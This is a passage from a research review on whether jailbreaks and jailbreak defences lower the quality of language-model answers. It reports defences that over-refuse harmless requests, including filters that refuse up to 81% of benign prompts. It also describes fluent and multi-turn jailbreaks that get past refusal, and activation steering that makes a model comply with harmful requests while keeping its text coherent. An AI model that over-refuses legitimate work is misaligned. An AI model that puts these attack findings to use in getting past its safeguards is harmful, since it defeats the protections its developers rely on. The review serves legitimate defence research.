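A larger comparison found that the loss of output quality also depends on the model being defended. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six small open models. One defence examines the user's request before the model answers. On Mistral 7B, it cut the share of unsafe requests the model accepted from 28% to 1%. But it also raised full refusals of safe prompts with alarming wording from 0.4% to 80.8%, and lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 55% to 1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same defence left maths accuracy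 at 81% and raised those refusals only from 4.8% to 17.2%, but it lowered accuracy on health questions from 53% to 14%.

The same study recommends the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants because it preserved accuracy on test questions and required little computation. That advice is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the filter made the models fully refuse 43% to 45% of ordinary user queries, compared with 2% to 3% without a defence. Mai and colleagues saw no extra refusals from a filter of this kind, so the two teams probably set it up differently. The defences also varied widely in how much computation they required. A method that runs several altered copies of each prompt increased the latency and energy use of Llama 3.1 8B by more than 400%.

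A defence can block every attack by blocking every input, much as a classifier that gives every input the same answer can't be pushed into changing it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences for AI agents, found two that reduced attacks' success rate to zero but also rejected every harmless test prompt. Once the survey accounted for usefulness and running costs, the undefended models ranked among the top three configurations.

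Between these extremes, a better design can block more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. *TERM* (2026) reports a defence that, on each of three models, blocked the most attacks and caused the fewest needless refusals of the defences compared. Its developers ran the comparison themselves, but Anthropic's deployed classifiers improved similarly. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In a trial on live traffic, the newer version flagged 0.05% of exchanges, and human testers found it the most robust of the systems they attacked.

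Part of the improvement came from judging each answer together with the request that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this design with the earlier one, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and two in about 226,000 on the newer one. The newer rate is about half the earlier one, but at the earlier rate testers would have found only about four in the second test, so luck could explain much of the difference.

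Each classifier still involves a tradeoff. Its developer must choose how suspicious an exchange has to look before the system blocks it, and a stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more harmless conversations. A better classifier can block more attacks and fewer harmless conversations, just as a better jailbreak can succeed more often and produce higher-quality output.

Anthropic's classifiers also have an easier task than the defences that Mai and colleagues tested. They screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most conversations are far from that subject. Yang and colleagues would expect little conflict between accuracy and robustness in this situation. The refusal rate may therefore be much higher than average among people whose legitimate work is close to the boundary, such as toxicologists.

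## Must an input unlike ordinary text produce a worse answer?

An input unlike ordinary text need not produce a much worse answer, since some gibberish barely affects a model's accuracy. Many jailbreaks look nothing like ordinary writing, and this might still lower output quality, because language models generally do best on text that resembles their training data. If stronger attacks also had to be stranger, the tradeoff would be inherent, but some jailbreaks in fluent English often get past refusal.

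### Images on and off the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, and only a tiny fraction look like handwritten digits. The digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. A writer can slant a 5, thicken its strokes or lengthen its tail, and each change alters many pixels at once. The images that look like digits make up the data manifold. Slightly slanting the 5 moves the image along the manifold, while adding faint grey specks to the background moves it off, because the backgrounds of real examples are blank.

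In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested whether adversarial images leave this region. They generated their own images by shifting, stretching and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly where the manifold was. They attacked a classifier by making small changes to the pixels, then looked for the nearest image their generator could have produced. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold. They found the same pattern with real handwritten characters, although they could only approximate the manifold for those.

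Adversarial images also exist on the manifold. The researchers found them by varying the settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so each altered image still looked natural. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar from a picture of a pullover. These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary ones.

Stutz and colleagues argue that resisting on-manifold attacks amounts to generalization, meaning accuracy on new natural images. An on-manifold adversarial image could have appeared in the test set, so misclassifying it is an ordinary mistake. Consistent with this, classifiers trained on more images made fewer test errors and also resisted on-manifold attacks better. Among classifiers without adversarial training, ordinary pixel attacks succeeded about equally often regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

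The researchers conclude that a classifier can be both robust and accurate if it has enough data. They also object that in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem, the attacker changes the correct answer. With the numbers used earlier, the altered weak features typically favour the wrong label by about 66 million to one, while the first feature favours the right label by only 19 to one, so even someone who knew the true probabilities would choose the wrong label. The theorem still holds, but the objection makes it less relevant to pictures that people can still recognize after an attack.

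### Errors that a person might make

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) criticize Stutz and colleagues for assuming that each class of image has a separate manifold. A hastily written 7 can look exactly like a 1, so the classes can meet. An attack near where they meet might cause an error that a person would also make.

To study such errors, Kindermans and Staats generated images of curves and trained a classifier to tell whether each curve crossed itself. A computer can work out the right answer for any curve, even after an attack has changed its shape. They trained on 66 million images to approximate unlimited data.

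| Classifier and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no attack | 98.75% |
| Ordinary classifier, attack on pixels | 12.86% |
| Ordinary classifier, most damaging attack along the manifold | 94.8% |
| Classifier trained on noisy images, attack on pixels | 92.84% |

The pixel attack was very hard to see but caused errors on nearly every kind of image, including obvious crossings. Attacks along the manifold mostly caused errors on curves that nearly crossed or barely crossed, and the researchers call these errors excusable. The comparison is inexact because the sizes of the two attacks are in different units, but the researchers reported the on-manifold attack that did the most damage.

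Training on noisy images in effect thickens the manifold to include the altered images. This restored most of the lost accuracy, which suggests the ordinary classifier failed because its training had not covered the region around the manifold. Covering that region gets harder as images get larger. With four times as many pixels and an equally strong attack per pixel, the noise-trained classifier's accuracy under attack was 88.5%.

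The most damaging attacks on image classifiers in these experiments left the manifold, but this doesn't show that leaving it is always damaging. Even for the noise-trained classifier, random noise did much less harm than an attack of the same size. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and a jailbreaker can look for a direction that preserves the quality of the answer.

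### The argument for language models

Language models get most of their knowledge and skills from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Safety training comes later and uses far less text. This suggests an argument that strong jailbreaks must lower output quality:

1. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining.
2. Jailbreaks succeed by using inputs that safety training did not cover.
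3. A model's abilities also weaken on inputs unlike its pretraining data.
4. Therefore, as attacks move further from ordinary text, they get past refusal more often and produce worse answers.

There is some evidence that safety training fails to cover strange inputs. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used an automated search to find gibberish that made a model produce a particular sentence. With Llama 2 7B, the search succeeded for 55% of harmful sentences, 40% of sentences from Wikipedia and 29% of news headlines. Safety training should make the harmful sentences harder to produce, but the researchers suggest that it had little effect on such unusual inputs.

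Another explanation is that the harmful sentences were easier targets for other reasons. The search succeeded on 71% of the shortest sentences and less than 10% of the longest, and it tended to do better on collections of more predictable text. The experiment is also weak evidence about output quality, because the researchers had to supply the sentence they wanted, and an attacker who could do that wouldn't need the model.

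But not all jailbreaks rely on gaps in coverage. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), cited by Zhu and colleagues, attribute jailbreaks to two causes. The first is that safety training fails to generalize to inputs the model can otherwise handle, and the second is a conflict between objectives, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can exploit that conflict in plain English, so the second cause gives no reason to expect stronger attacks to be stranger.

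The claim that ability weakens on unusual inputs also has some support. Gonen and colleagues (2022), cited by Cherepanova and Zou, found that models tended to perform better with lower-perplexity prompts, which are more natural to the model. But we can't infer from this tendency how far an attacker can go before ability declines seriously.

### The gap between refusal and ability

The argument fails at its last step, because a model can fail to refuse an input that it is still able to answer well. In the following invented example, the model has a baseline accuracy of 80%, and the argument's first three premises are true.

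| Distance from ordinary text | Attack gets past refusal | Accuracy when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 97% | 60% |
| 4 | 99% | 30% |

An attacker can stop at distance 2, where the attack gets past refusal 90% of the time and the jailbreak tax is about 1%. Going further would gain at most nine percentage points of attack strength and lose much more accuracy.

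The argument's first premise is that pretraining covers a wider range of inputs than safety training. If so, there should be inputs that the model understands but has not learned to refuse. To show that strong attacks must lower quality, one would have to show that the model refuses harmful requests in almost every form it can understand.

The gap can change as models develop. If better safety training reduced success at distance 2 to 5%, an attacker who wanted reliable answers would have to move to distance 3 and lose a quarter of the model's accuracy. If better pretraining raised accuracy at distance 3 to 79%, the attacker could move to distance 3 with almost no loss of accuracy. This would fit the finding by Zhu and colleagues that stronger Claude models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot.

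An attacker can also choose among inputs that are equally unlike ordinary text but affect refusal and ability very differently. For example, one prompt might put gibberish next to a clear question, while another scrambles the question itself. Both might get the same score on a single scale of strangeness, but only the second removes information the model needs.

### What distance means for text

The idea of a manifold is harder to apply to text than to images. Text consists of separate tokens, so there is no smooth surface of sentences to move along. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but can't move the word "cat" slightly toward another word.

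Researchers usually get around this by using embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) trained a generator to imitate the embeddings of natural text, then measured how far a given text's embedding was from the nearest one the generator could produce. They assumed that natural text forms several disconnected clusters instead of one continuous surface, and a generator that allowed for this worked much better.

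The main test used film reviews and three models that classified them as positive or negative. An attack replaced a few words in each review so that the model gave the wrong label. The altered reviews had embeddings much further from the manifold than the originals. Replacing the same proportion of words with random synonyms barely changed the distance, so changing words was not enough to move a review off the manifold.

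This supports the idea that adversarial text leaves the manifold, but the test may be partly circular. The classifier bases its label on the same embedding that the researchers measured, so an attack that changes the label has to move that embedding. The embedding might often end up between the clusters of positive and negative reviews, where there are few natural examples, but an attack chosen for another purpose might not move it there.

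The altered reviews were also meant to read naturally, since the attack had to keep their meaning close to the original. A text can therefore look ordinary to a person and still have an unusual embedding. A strange text may also produce an internal state much like that of a plain request. The effect of unusual text on answers is therefore a separate question from the effect of unusual internal states.

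The idea still guides work on defences. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes detecting attacks with a model trained to fill in missing words in normal text. The hypothesis is that this model will respond differently to off-manifold examples than to normal text. But a detector can flag an input as unusual without showing that a language model would answer it badly.

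Distance from ordinary text can also be misleading because tiny changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Cherepanova and Zou removed one token from each of their successful gibberish prompts, fewer than 20% still produced the target sentence. The shortened prompts were presumably about as far from ordinary text as the originals, so at least for gibberish of this kind, the model's behaviour does not change smoothly with distance.

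### Why perplexity is only a proxy

Perplexity is easier to calculate than distance from a manifold. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of log probabilities)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Rarer combinations of tokens have lower probabilities and so raise the perplexity.

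Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not how ordinary it is. Few natural documents look like a page containing the same rare symbol 500 times, but such a page has low perplexity because the symbols are easy to predict after the first few. Many ciphers have a milder form of this property. Zhu and colleagues found that repetitive symbols, each fairly predictable, were common in the encodings that lengthened prompts the most.

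The score also depends on the text used to build the measuring model. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built a filter from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in a mostly English collection. It rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German, 69% in Finnish and none in Chinese. These differences reflect the filter's data and the way it splits words into tokens, and are weak evidence of how well a multilingual model would answer.

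### Strong attacks in ordinary language

Fluent jailbreaks are the simplest evidence that a strong attack can read like ordinary text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 of them, mostly from public sources, on six open models. A perplexity filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, so all 346 successful jailbreaks in the 3,000 recorded trials got past it. The paper cites an earlier finding that, by contrast, nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known optimised attack had a perplexity above 1,000.

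The 3,000 trials repeat the same 100 prompts across models and thresholds, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts would provide. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 56% of the time against Granite 4.1 and 24% against Phi-4, but never against the other four models.

Spreading a request over several polite messages worked more widely. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the four models that had refused every single-message attack, but in a separate test with four messages per conversation, attacks against it succeeded in 76% of conversations. The average success rate across the six models was 42%, even with a monitor checking the conversation after each message. Pratap and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, so their results show only that ordinary-looking text can get past refusal.

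Some attacks become weaker when they have to look more ordinary. Boreiko and colleagues compared five automated attacks on ten open models, with and without their filter for strange text. They adapted each attack to search only for prompts that would pass the filter. The strongest attack's average success rate fell from 89% without the filter to 82% with it. Three attacks designed to produce more fluent text had average success rates between 10% and 22% without the filter.

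An attack that passed this filter was not necessarily fluent, because the researchers had set the filter to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. They also tried a stricter setting on Llama 2 7B that accepted 95%. The strongest attack's success rate then reached only about 25%, down from about 62% under the looser setting. For this attack and this model, requiring more ordinary text did weaken the attack. But the stricter setting would also block many legitimate requests, and other attacks may not depend on strange text in the same way.

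On Llama 2 7B, even the permissive filter raised the median computation needed for the strongest attack by about half and lowered the attack's success rate on a sample of 50 requests from 90% to 62%. This fits the view that ordinary-looking attacks exist but take more effort to find. However, the researchers judged success by whether an answer was harmful and relevant, so they did not test whether the more ordinary prompts got better answers.

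### Answering questions about unreadable text

If unusual input by itself made models less capable, they should do badly on text that people can't read. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this without jailbreaks in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for strings that look to a person like a jumble of words, symbols and code, but that two small models could translate back into the original text. They then gave the strings to other models and asked questions about them in plain English.

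In the reading task, the original texts described things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory. The maths task used 100 easy word problems. For comparison, the researchers also shuffled the words of each original text and inserted special characters. The table shows accuracy for the five models that weren't used in the search.

| Model | Reading: plain | Reading: shuffled | Reading: unreadable | Maths: plain | Maths: shuffled | Maths: unreadable |
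|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

On average, the models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on the reading task and 61.6% on the maths task, so a model can still use text that people can't read. But the losses are substantial, and they show that strange inputs can reduce accuracy even when there is no refusal to overcome.

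The reading result probably overstates how much the models understood. Duan and colleagues marked an answer correct if it contained the right keyword, and their strings still contained many of the original words, so a model could sometimes have picked out a likely name without understanding the sentence. Such clues were enough for the models to answer 54% of the reading questions correctly from shuffled text, but only 27% of the maths problems, where they had to work out how the quantities were related.

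The maths result may overstate how much strange text harms answers, because some strings may have lost information from the original problem. A model can still solve a problem about a gardener who plants seven rows of four bulbs if the string no longer makes clear which number refers to the rows, since it can multiply seven by four either way. But if two gardeners plant different numbers of rows, the same ambiguity could make the problem unsolvable. The researchers expect that a better search would produce strings that models can use more accurately. To separate the effect of strangeness from that of lost information, they could ask several models to reconstruct each problem from its string and count errors only where the reconstruction was complete.

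Larger models did not always keep more of their accuracy. Llama 3 70B kept 75% of its maths accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally a more capable model, kept 56%. These models are now old. Duan and colleagues optimised the strings on two small open models, so the results may also depend on how similar each tested model was to those two.

Models seem to learn to use such text at least partly during pretraining. In the researchers' tests, two models that had not yet been trained as assistants kept about half of their maths accuracy after seeing eight worked examples in ordinary language. This supports the premise that pretraining teaches models to handle text well beyond the kinds that safety training is likely to cover.

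The experiment is also harsher than many jailbreaks, because it replaced the information the model needed. An optimised attack can put gibberish around the question and leave the question itself readable. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 attacks, including one of this kind, which caused almost no loss of ability in any of the Claude models, from the weakest to the strongest. That attack may no longer get past safeguards, but the result shows that a model can keep almost all of its ability under a strange prompt if it can still find and read the question.

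### Perplexity and loss across 28 jailbreaks

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a general link between strange prompts and lost accuracy. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to calculate the average perplexity of each jailbreak's prompts, then compared it with the jailbreak's average relative loss across all the tests and model configurations. The correlation was −0.25 and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Jailbreaks with more surprising prompts tended to have slightly smaller losses, the opposite of what we would expect if unusual inputs led to worse answers.

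The correlation is probably negative because longer jailbreaks tended to have lower perplexity but cause larger losses. After controlling for length, the researchers found a correlation of 0.13 (*p* = 0.50). They conclude that models struggle with the amount of text they have to decode rather than its novelty.

With only 28 jailbreaks, the test could easily have missed a real effect, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.37 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. After the correction for length, the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation of about −0.3 to a moderate positive one of about 0.5. A very strong link is therefore unlikely, but one large enough to matter to attackers is still possible.

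Averaging across models may also have hidden an effect. If strange text made Haiku 4.5's answers much worse but didn't affect Opus 4.6's, the combined figure would understate the problem for the weaker model. The people who wrote the jailbreaks had also presumably discarded prompts that produced nonsense, so the collection probably lacks many of the inputs that were both very strange and very damaging.

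The larger problem is that perplexity doesn't capture every way an input can be unusual. Most of the jailbreaks were encoding attacks, and a long cipher made of predictable symbols can be far from ordinary text without having high perplexity. Controlling for length could also remove part of the effect, since being much longer than a normal question is one way for an input to be unusual. The study is therefore good evidence that perplexity is a poor predictor of lost quality, but much weaker evidence that unusual inputs in general don't reduce quality.

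A better test would change how unusual a prompt is without changing its length or the information in it. For example, researchers could put the same readable question beside equally long passages of ordinary prose, shuffled words and random tokens. They could also rewrite the question itself in increasingly rare styles and have people check that its meaning stayed the same. If accuracy fell only when the question became hard to read, an attacker could use very strange text elsewhere in the prompt without making the answer worse.

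## Does pushing harder on a model's internal state always damage its answers?

In published experiments, pushing hard enough on a model's internal state has ruined its text, but small pushes did little harm, and better-aimed pushes could be stronger before they caused damage. These experiments use steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The vector is a list of the same length and acts as a direction. Researchers usually find it by comparing the activations from contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then choose how much of it to add.

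That amount, the steering strength, is a single number, whereas jailbreaks differ from each other in many ways at once. This makes steering a cleaner test of whether pushing harder reduces output quality. Steering changes the model's internals instead of its input, so it isn't strictly a jailbreak. Steering strength is also different from attack strength, which is how often an attack gets past refusal. Increasing the steering strength can even reduce the intended effect.

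### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived one formula for what steering gains and another for what it costs. They score each answer +1 if it shows the behaviour they want and −1 if it doesn't. The average score, B, is −0.5 if the behaviour appears in 25% of answers and 0.5 if it appears in 75%. Their first theorem sets a minimum for B after steering:

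B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

- r is the steering strength.
- B₀ is the average score without steering.
- λ is how far the model's final internal state moves for each unit of strength.
- Δ is the smallest advantage that a wanted answer gains over an unwanted one for each unit that the final state moves.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse.

Unless B₀ is very close to −1, the minimum rises roughly linearly and then levels off near 1. The mathematics is the same whether the wanted behaviour is refusing harmful requests or complying with them.

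The second theorem sets a maximum for the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × α(1 − ε) × (1 + λ²σ²β²r²/2)]

- P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering.
- 1 − ε is the share of probability that the model gives to its T most likely answers. The theorem ignores the rest.
- σ is the standard deviation of the push's effects on those answers' scores, for each unit that the final state moves.
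- β is a typical size, in units of σ, of the push's effect on a wrong answer relative to the correct one.
- α measures how evenly the push divides the wrong answers between those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose ground to it.

This maximum holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers, or 80% if there are ten. In the other cases, the push happens to raise or lower the correct answer's probability relative to every wrong answer.

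The table shows an example with B₀ = −0.5, Δλ = 1, P₀ = 0.9, and λ²σ²β²/2 = 0.125. Setting α(1 − ε) to 1 makes the maximum start at the model's true accuracy.

| Steering strength | Minimum B, theorem as stated | Minimum B, according to the proof | Maximum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.05 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 86% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 75% |

B has two columns because the paper's proof gives Δλ/2 where the theorem has Δλ. The proof is right on this point, so the same guarantee requires twice the strength. The overall pattern holds after the correction. Between strengths 0 and 2, the guaranteed B rises by 0.92 while the maximum accuracy falls by 4 points. Between 2 and 4, B rises by about half as much and accuracy falls by 11 points.

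### Where the square comes from

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and two wrong answers 5% each. A push of strength 1 multiplies one wrong answer's odds against the correct answer by 1.65 and the other's by 0.61. Their combined odds rise by 13%, and accuracy falls to 88.9%. At strength 2, the multipliers are 2.72 and 0.37, the combined odds are 54% higher than with no push, and accuracy falls to 85.4%. Doubling the strength roughly quadruples the loss of accuracy. Small pushes reduce accuracy only slightly because their effects on the different wrong answers nearly cancel.

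This result assumes that the push has a random effect on the distinctions the task needs. If the push changed the scores of all three answers by the same amount, accuracy would stay at 90% at any strength. If it lowered only the scores of the two wrong answers, accuracy would rise.

In principle, there is plenty of room for such a selective push. Each activation in Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, contains 5,120 numbers, while keeping the relative scores of ten candidate answers fixed imposes only nine conditions. But a long answer requires a new choice at every token, so the conditions accumulate. A push in an early layer also passes through the rest of the network, which may turn a harmless change into a damaging one. The push must also change the behaviour, and if the model used the same directions for the behaviour and the task, no push could affect one without the other.

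The theorem is also weaker than the table suggests. The definition in the proof limits α to at most ½. With α(1 − ε) = ½, the maximum in the example starts at about 95% and doesn't fall below the model's true accuracy of 90% until the strength passes 2.8, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss before that point.

The upper limit on accuracy can't guarantee that small pushes are safe either, although Wolf and colleagues draw that conclusion, because actual accuracy could be far below the limit. The near-cancellation in the example and experimental results are better evidence that small pushes do little damage to accuracy.

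The theorem also doesn't directly cover jailbreaks, because it applies to questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, and a dangerous question is clearly related to refusal. Its premise might still hold later in the answer, when the model chooses between two quantities or two names, since refusal has little to do with that choice.

### Steering Llama towards safety and away from it

Wolf and colleagues tested their formulas on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the version without safety training towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the safety-trained version in the opposite direction. In all four cases, B followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to take it from negative to positive.

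With the same vectors applied, they gave the models MMLU questions on international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The probability of the correct answer was highest near zero strength and fell roughly quadratically from there. The loss was modest at a strength of 2.5, but at high strengths the probability approached 25%, the same as guessing. The safety-trained model's scores on programming tasks fell similarly.

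Accuracy fell whether the model was pushed towards safer or less safe behaviour. This suggests that forcing activations in one direction generally reduces accuracy, and that the loss is not a defence provided by safety training. A developer who steers a model towards refusal would also lose accuracy.

The curves had the predicted shape, but the researchers had to fit their steepness to the data. For behaviour, the fitted Δλ was between 0.5 and 3, while direct measurements of the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. For accuracy, the fitted λσβ was 0.33 to 0.66, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 from direct measurements. These gaps are consistent with the theorems, which only set a minimum for the gain and a maximum for accuracy. But they mean that the directly measured values would tend to underestimate both how much a push changes behaviour and how much it reduces accuracy.

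The researchers also tested the premise about randomness. For each MMLU question, they took the ten most likely next tokens and measured how steering changed each one's score relative to the correct answer's. The changes roughly followed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to the steering strength, so the premise was reasonable for these vectors. But nobody had chosen the vectors to preserve the model's MMLU answers, so the test shows the effect of ordinary steering without establishing that all steering must have it.

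### Pushing until the text falls apart

Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can still write. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector that made it answer harmful requests, then gave it the 313 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT. A second model rated the coherence of each response from 0 to 100, and responses above 50 passed. All 313 responses passed at strength 1, 63 passed at strength 3, and four passed at strength 5.

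The number of responses that were both harmful and coherent rose from one at strength 1 to 117 at strength 2.5, then fell to 40 at strength 3 and zero at strength 5. At strength 5 the model had stopped producing usable text, but an evaluator who looked only at the zero might conclude that it had become safe again. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent responses were harmful, so the push was still changing the model's behaviour in the responses that remained coherent.

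An attacker would have no reason to go past the peak, because beyond it both coherence and the number of harmful answers fall. The peak is weak evidence of how useful the answers were, because Cao and colleagues counted any response with a StrongREJECT score above zero as harmful, and their coherence rating doesn't measure factual accuracy.

The same nominal strength can do very different amounts of damage. In a control experiment, a different vector at strength 3, applied in other layers, left all 313 responses coherent. None of those responses was harmful, so the experiment isn't an example of a strong attack without loss of quality. The vector may also have been shorter, which would make the push smaller at the same setting, so we can't judge the size of a push from its nominal strength alone.

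The intended effect can also rise and then fall when the behaviour isn't harmful. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous scientists, at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the intended trait became more pronounced at low strengths, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. A minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

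Across all the researchers' trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers asked for the behaviour in the prompt instead. The steered average presumably includes many trials at excessive strengths, so the gap overstates how much coherence a careful user would lose.

Knowledge tests can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered two small open models towards six personas, including a humorous one and a malicious one. Even at strengths where the models' longer answers had become incoherent, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except one that made up facts.

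This seems to conflict with the losses on MMLU that Wolf and colleagues found, but the studies used different models, vectors, ranges of steering strength and measures. Izawa and colleagues recorded the model's top choice, which can stay the same while the probability of the correct answer falls from 90% to 60%. A model can also pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, so multiple-choice scores may understate the damage from steering.

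### Leaving the activation manifold

One explanation for the collapse is that strong steering produces activations that never occur when the model processes ordinary text. This idea resembles the data manifold in vision but concerns internal states instead of inputs. According to *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), activations for inputs that a model handles well lie on or near a thin region called the activation manifold. The later layers have learned to process activations from that region and are less reliable on others.

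To separate the effect of steering from its damage to the model's answers, the researchers gave a model pairs of answers, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. Preference is how the model divides its probability between the two answers, and utility is the total probability it gives them. In an invented example, a model initially gives a positive restaurant review a probability of 6% and a negative one 14%. Its preference for the positive review is 30% and its utility is 20%. After steering, the probabilities are 9% and 1%. Preference has risen to 90%, but utility has halved to 10% because more of the probability now goes to other text.

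On two open models, preference at first changed roughly in a straight line with strength and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues describe the decline with a factor D, which multiplies the model's original log-odds of a useful answer. In simplified form:

D = (1 + r²/L)^(−p)

Here p controls how quickly D falls at high strengths, and L is large if the push runs along the manifold and small if it cuts across it. With p = 1, D at strength 4 is 0.86 if L = 100 but only 0.2 if L = 4. Near zero strength, D falls with the square of the strength, so this account and Wolf and colleagues' account both predict a parabola, but for different reasons.

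The formula fits the data closely, with most R² values above 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). The close fit is weak evidence for a manifold, because the full formula has eight adjustable constants for each utility curve, and many smooth formulas with that many constants would fit too. The researchers never measured how far an activation was from the manifold. Their definition of utility could also exaggerate the damage, since a steered model that wrote a different but equally good review would score lower.

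Moving steered activations back towards the manifold is a more direct test. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion activations that Llama models produced while reading web pages. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into new examples that resemble its training data. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mixed it with noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise step by step. This replaced some of the activation's unusual details with typical ones.

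They tested this correction on 500 randomly chosen directions in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At a given level of fluency, the corrected model expressed the intended concept more strongly than the uncorrected one. In one example, the uncorrected model kept repeating a phrase about determining a method, while the corrected model wrote a readable sentence on the intended subject. Correcting an activation partly undoes the push, which alone would improve fluency, but comparing results at equal fluency largely removes this concern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that leaving the manifold causes some of the damage.

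This doesn't show that leaving the manifold causes all of the damage. For one persona, the corrected model at strength 3 was as fluent as the uncorrected model at strength 2, but both scored only 34 out of 100. The correction, which passes activations through the diffusion model, also made Llama slightly worse at predicting text even without steering. Larger diffusion models, trained with more computation, gave better results on a smaller Llama model, so the remaining loss may shrink further, but whether it would reach zero is unknown.

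### Aiming the push more narrowly

Better steering vectors also improve the balance between effect and quality. Xu and colleagues developed a training method called SPLIT, which strengthens the preference for one answer in each pair while keeping both probable. They scored steered text from 0 to 2 on a combined measure of the intended concept, fluency and instruction following. A vector made by averaging differences between examples scored about 1.1 on one model and 1.0 on the other, while SPLIT scored about 1.65 on both. The best earlier training method had already reached 1.56 and 1.64, so most of the improvement came from training the vector instead of averaging. The researchers say SPLIT isn't guaranteed to avoid side effects at extreme strengths.

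Building the vector from more data sometimes reduces the damage. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that a vector built from more examples could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed. A larger sample averages out accidental differences between the examples, which would otherwise become part of the vector. This fits the idea that much of the damage is noise, and it supports the view that attackers can preserve quality by putting in more effort.

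Most steering acts on the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, where the persona is mixed with everything else the model is processing. Izawa and colleagues instead steered only three attention heads, small components that carry information between positions in the text. They calculated that, with coherence at 80 or above, the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B could reach an average humour score of 17.8 with the usual method and 60.7 with the three heads.

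Pushing on these heads gave the best balance in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama 3.1 8B. The three exceptions on Llama all involved strengthening undesirable traits (malice, flattery and making up facts). With these traits, the narrower push also sometimes lowered scores for knowledge and following instructions more than the usual method did. The researchers suggest that harmful responses depend on parts of the model that overlap with factual reasoning. If so, a push towards harmful answers may be harder to make without affecting other abilities than a push towards jokes. But playing a malicious character is different from answering a forbidden question well, so the result may not apply to jailbreaks.

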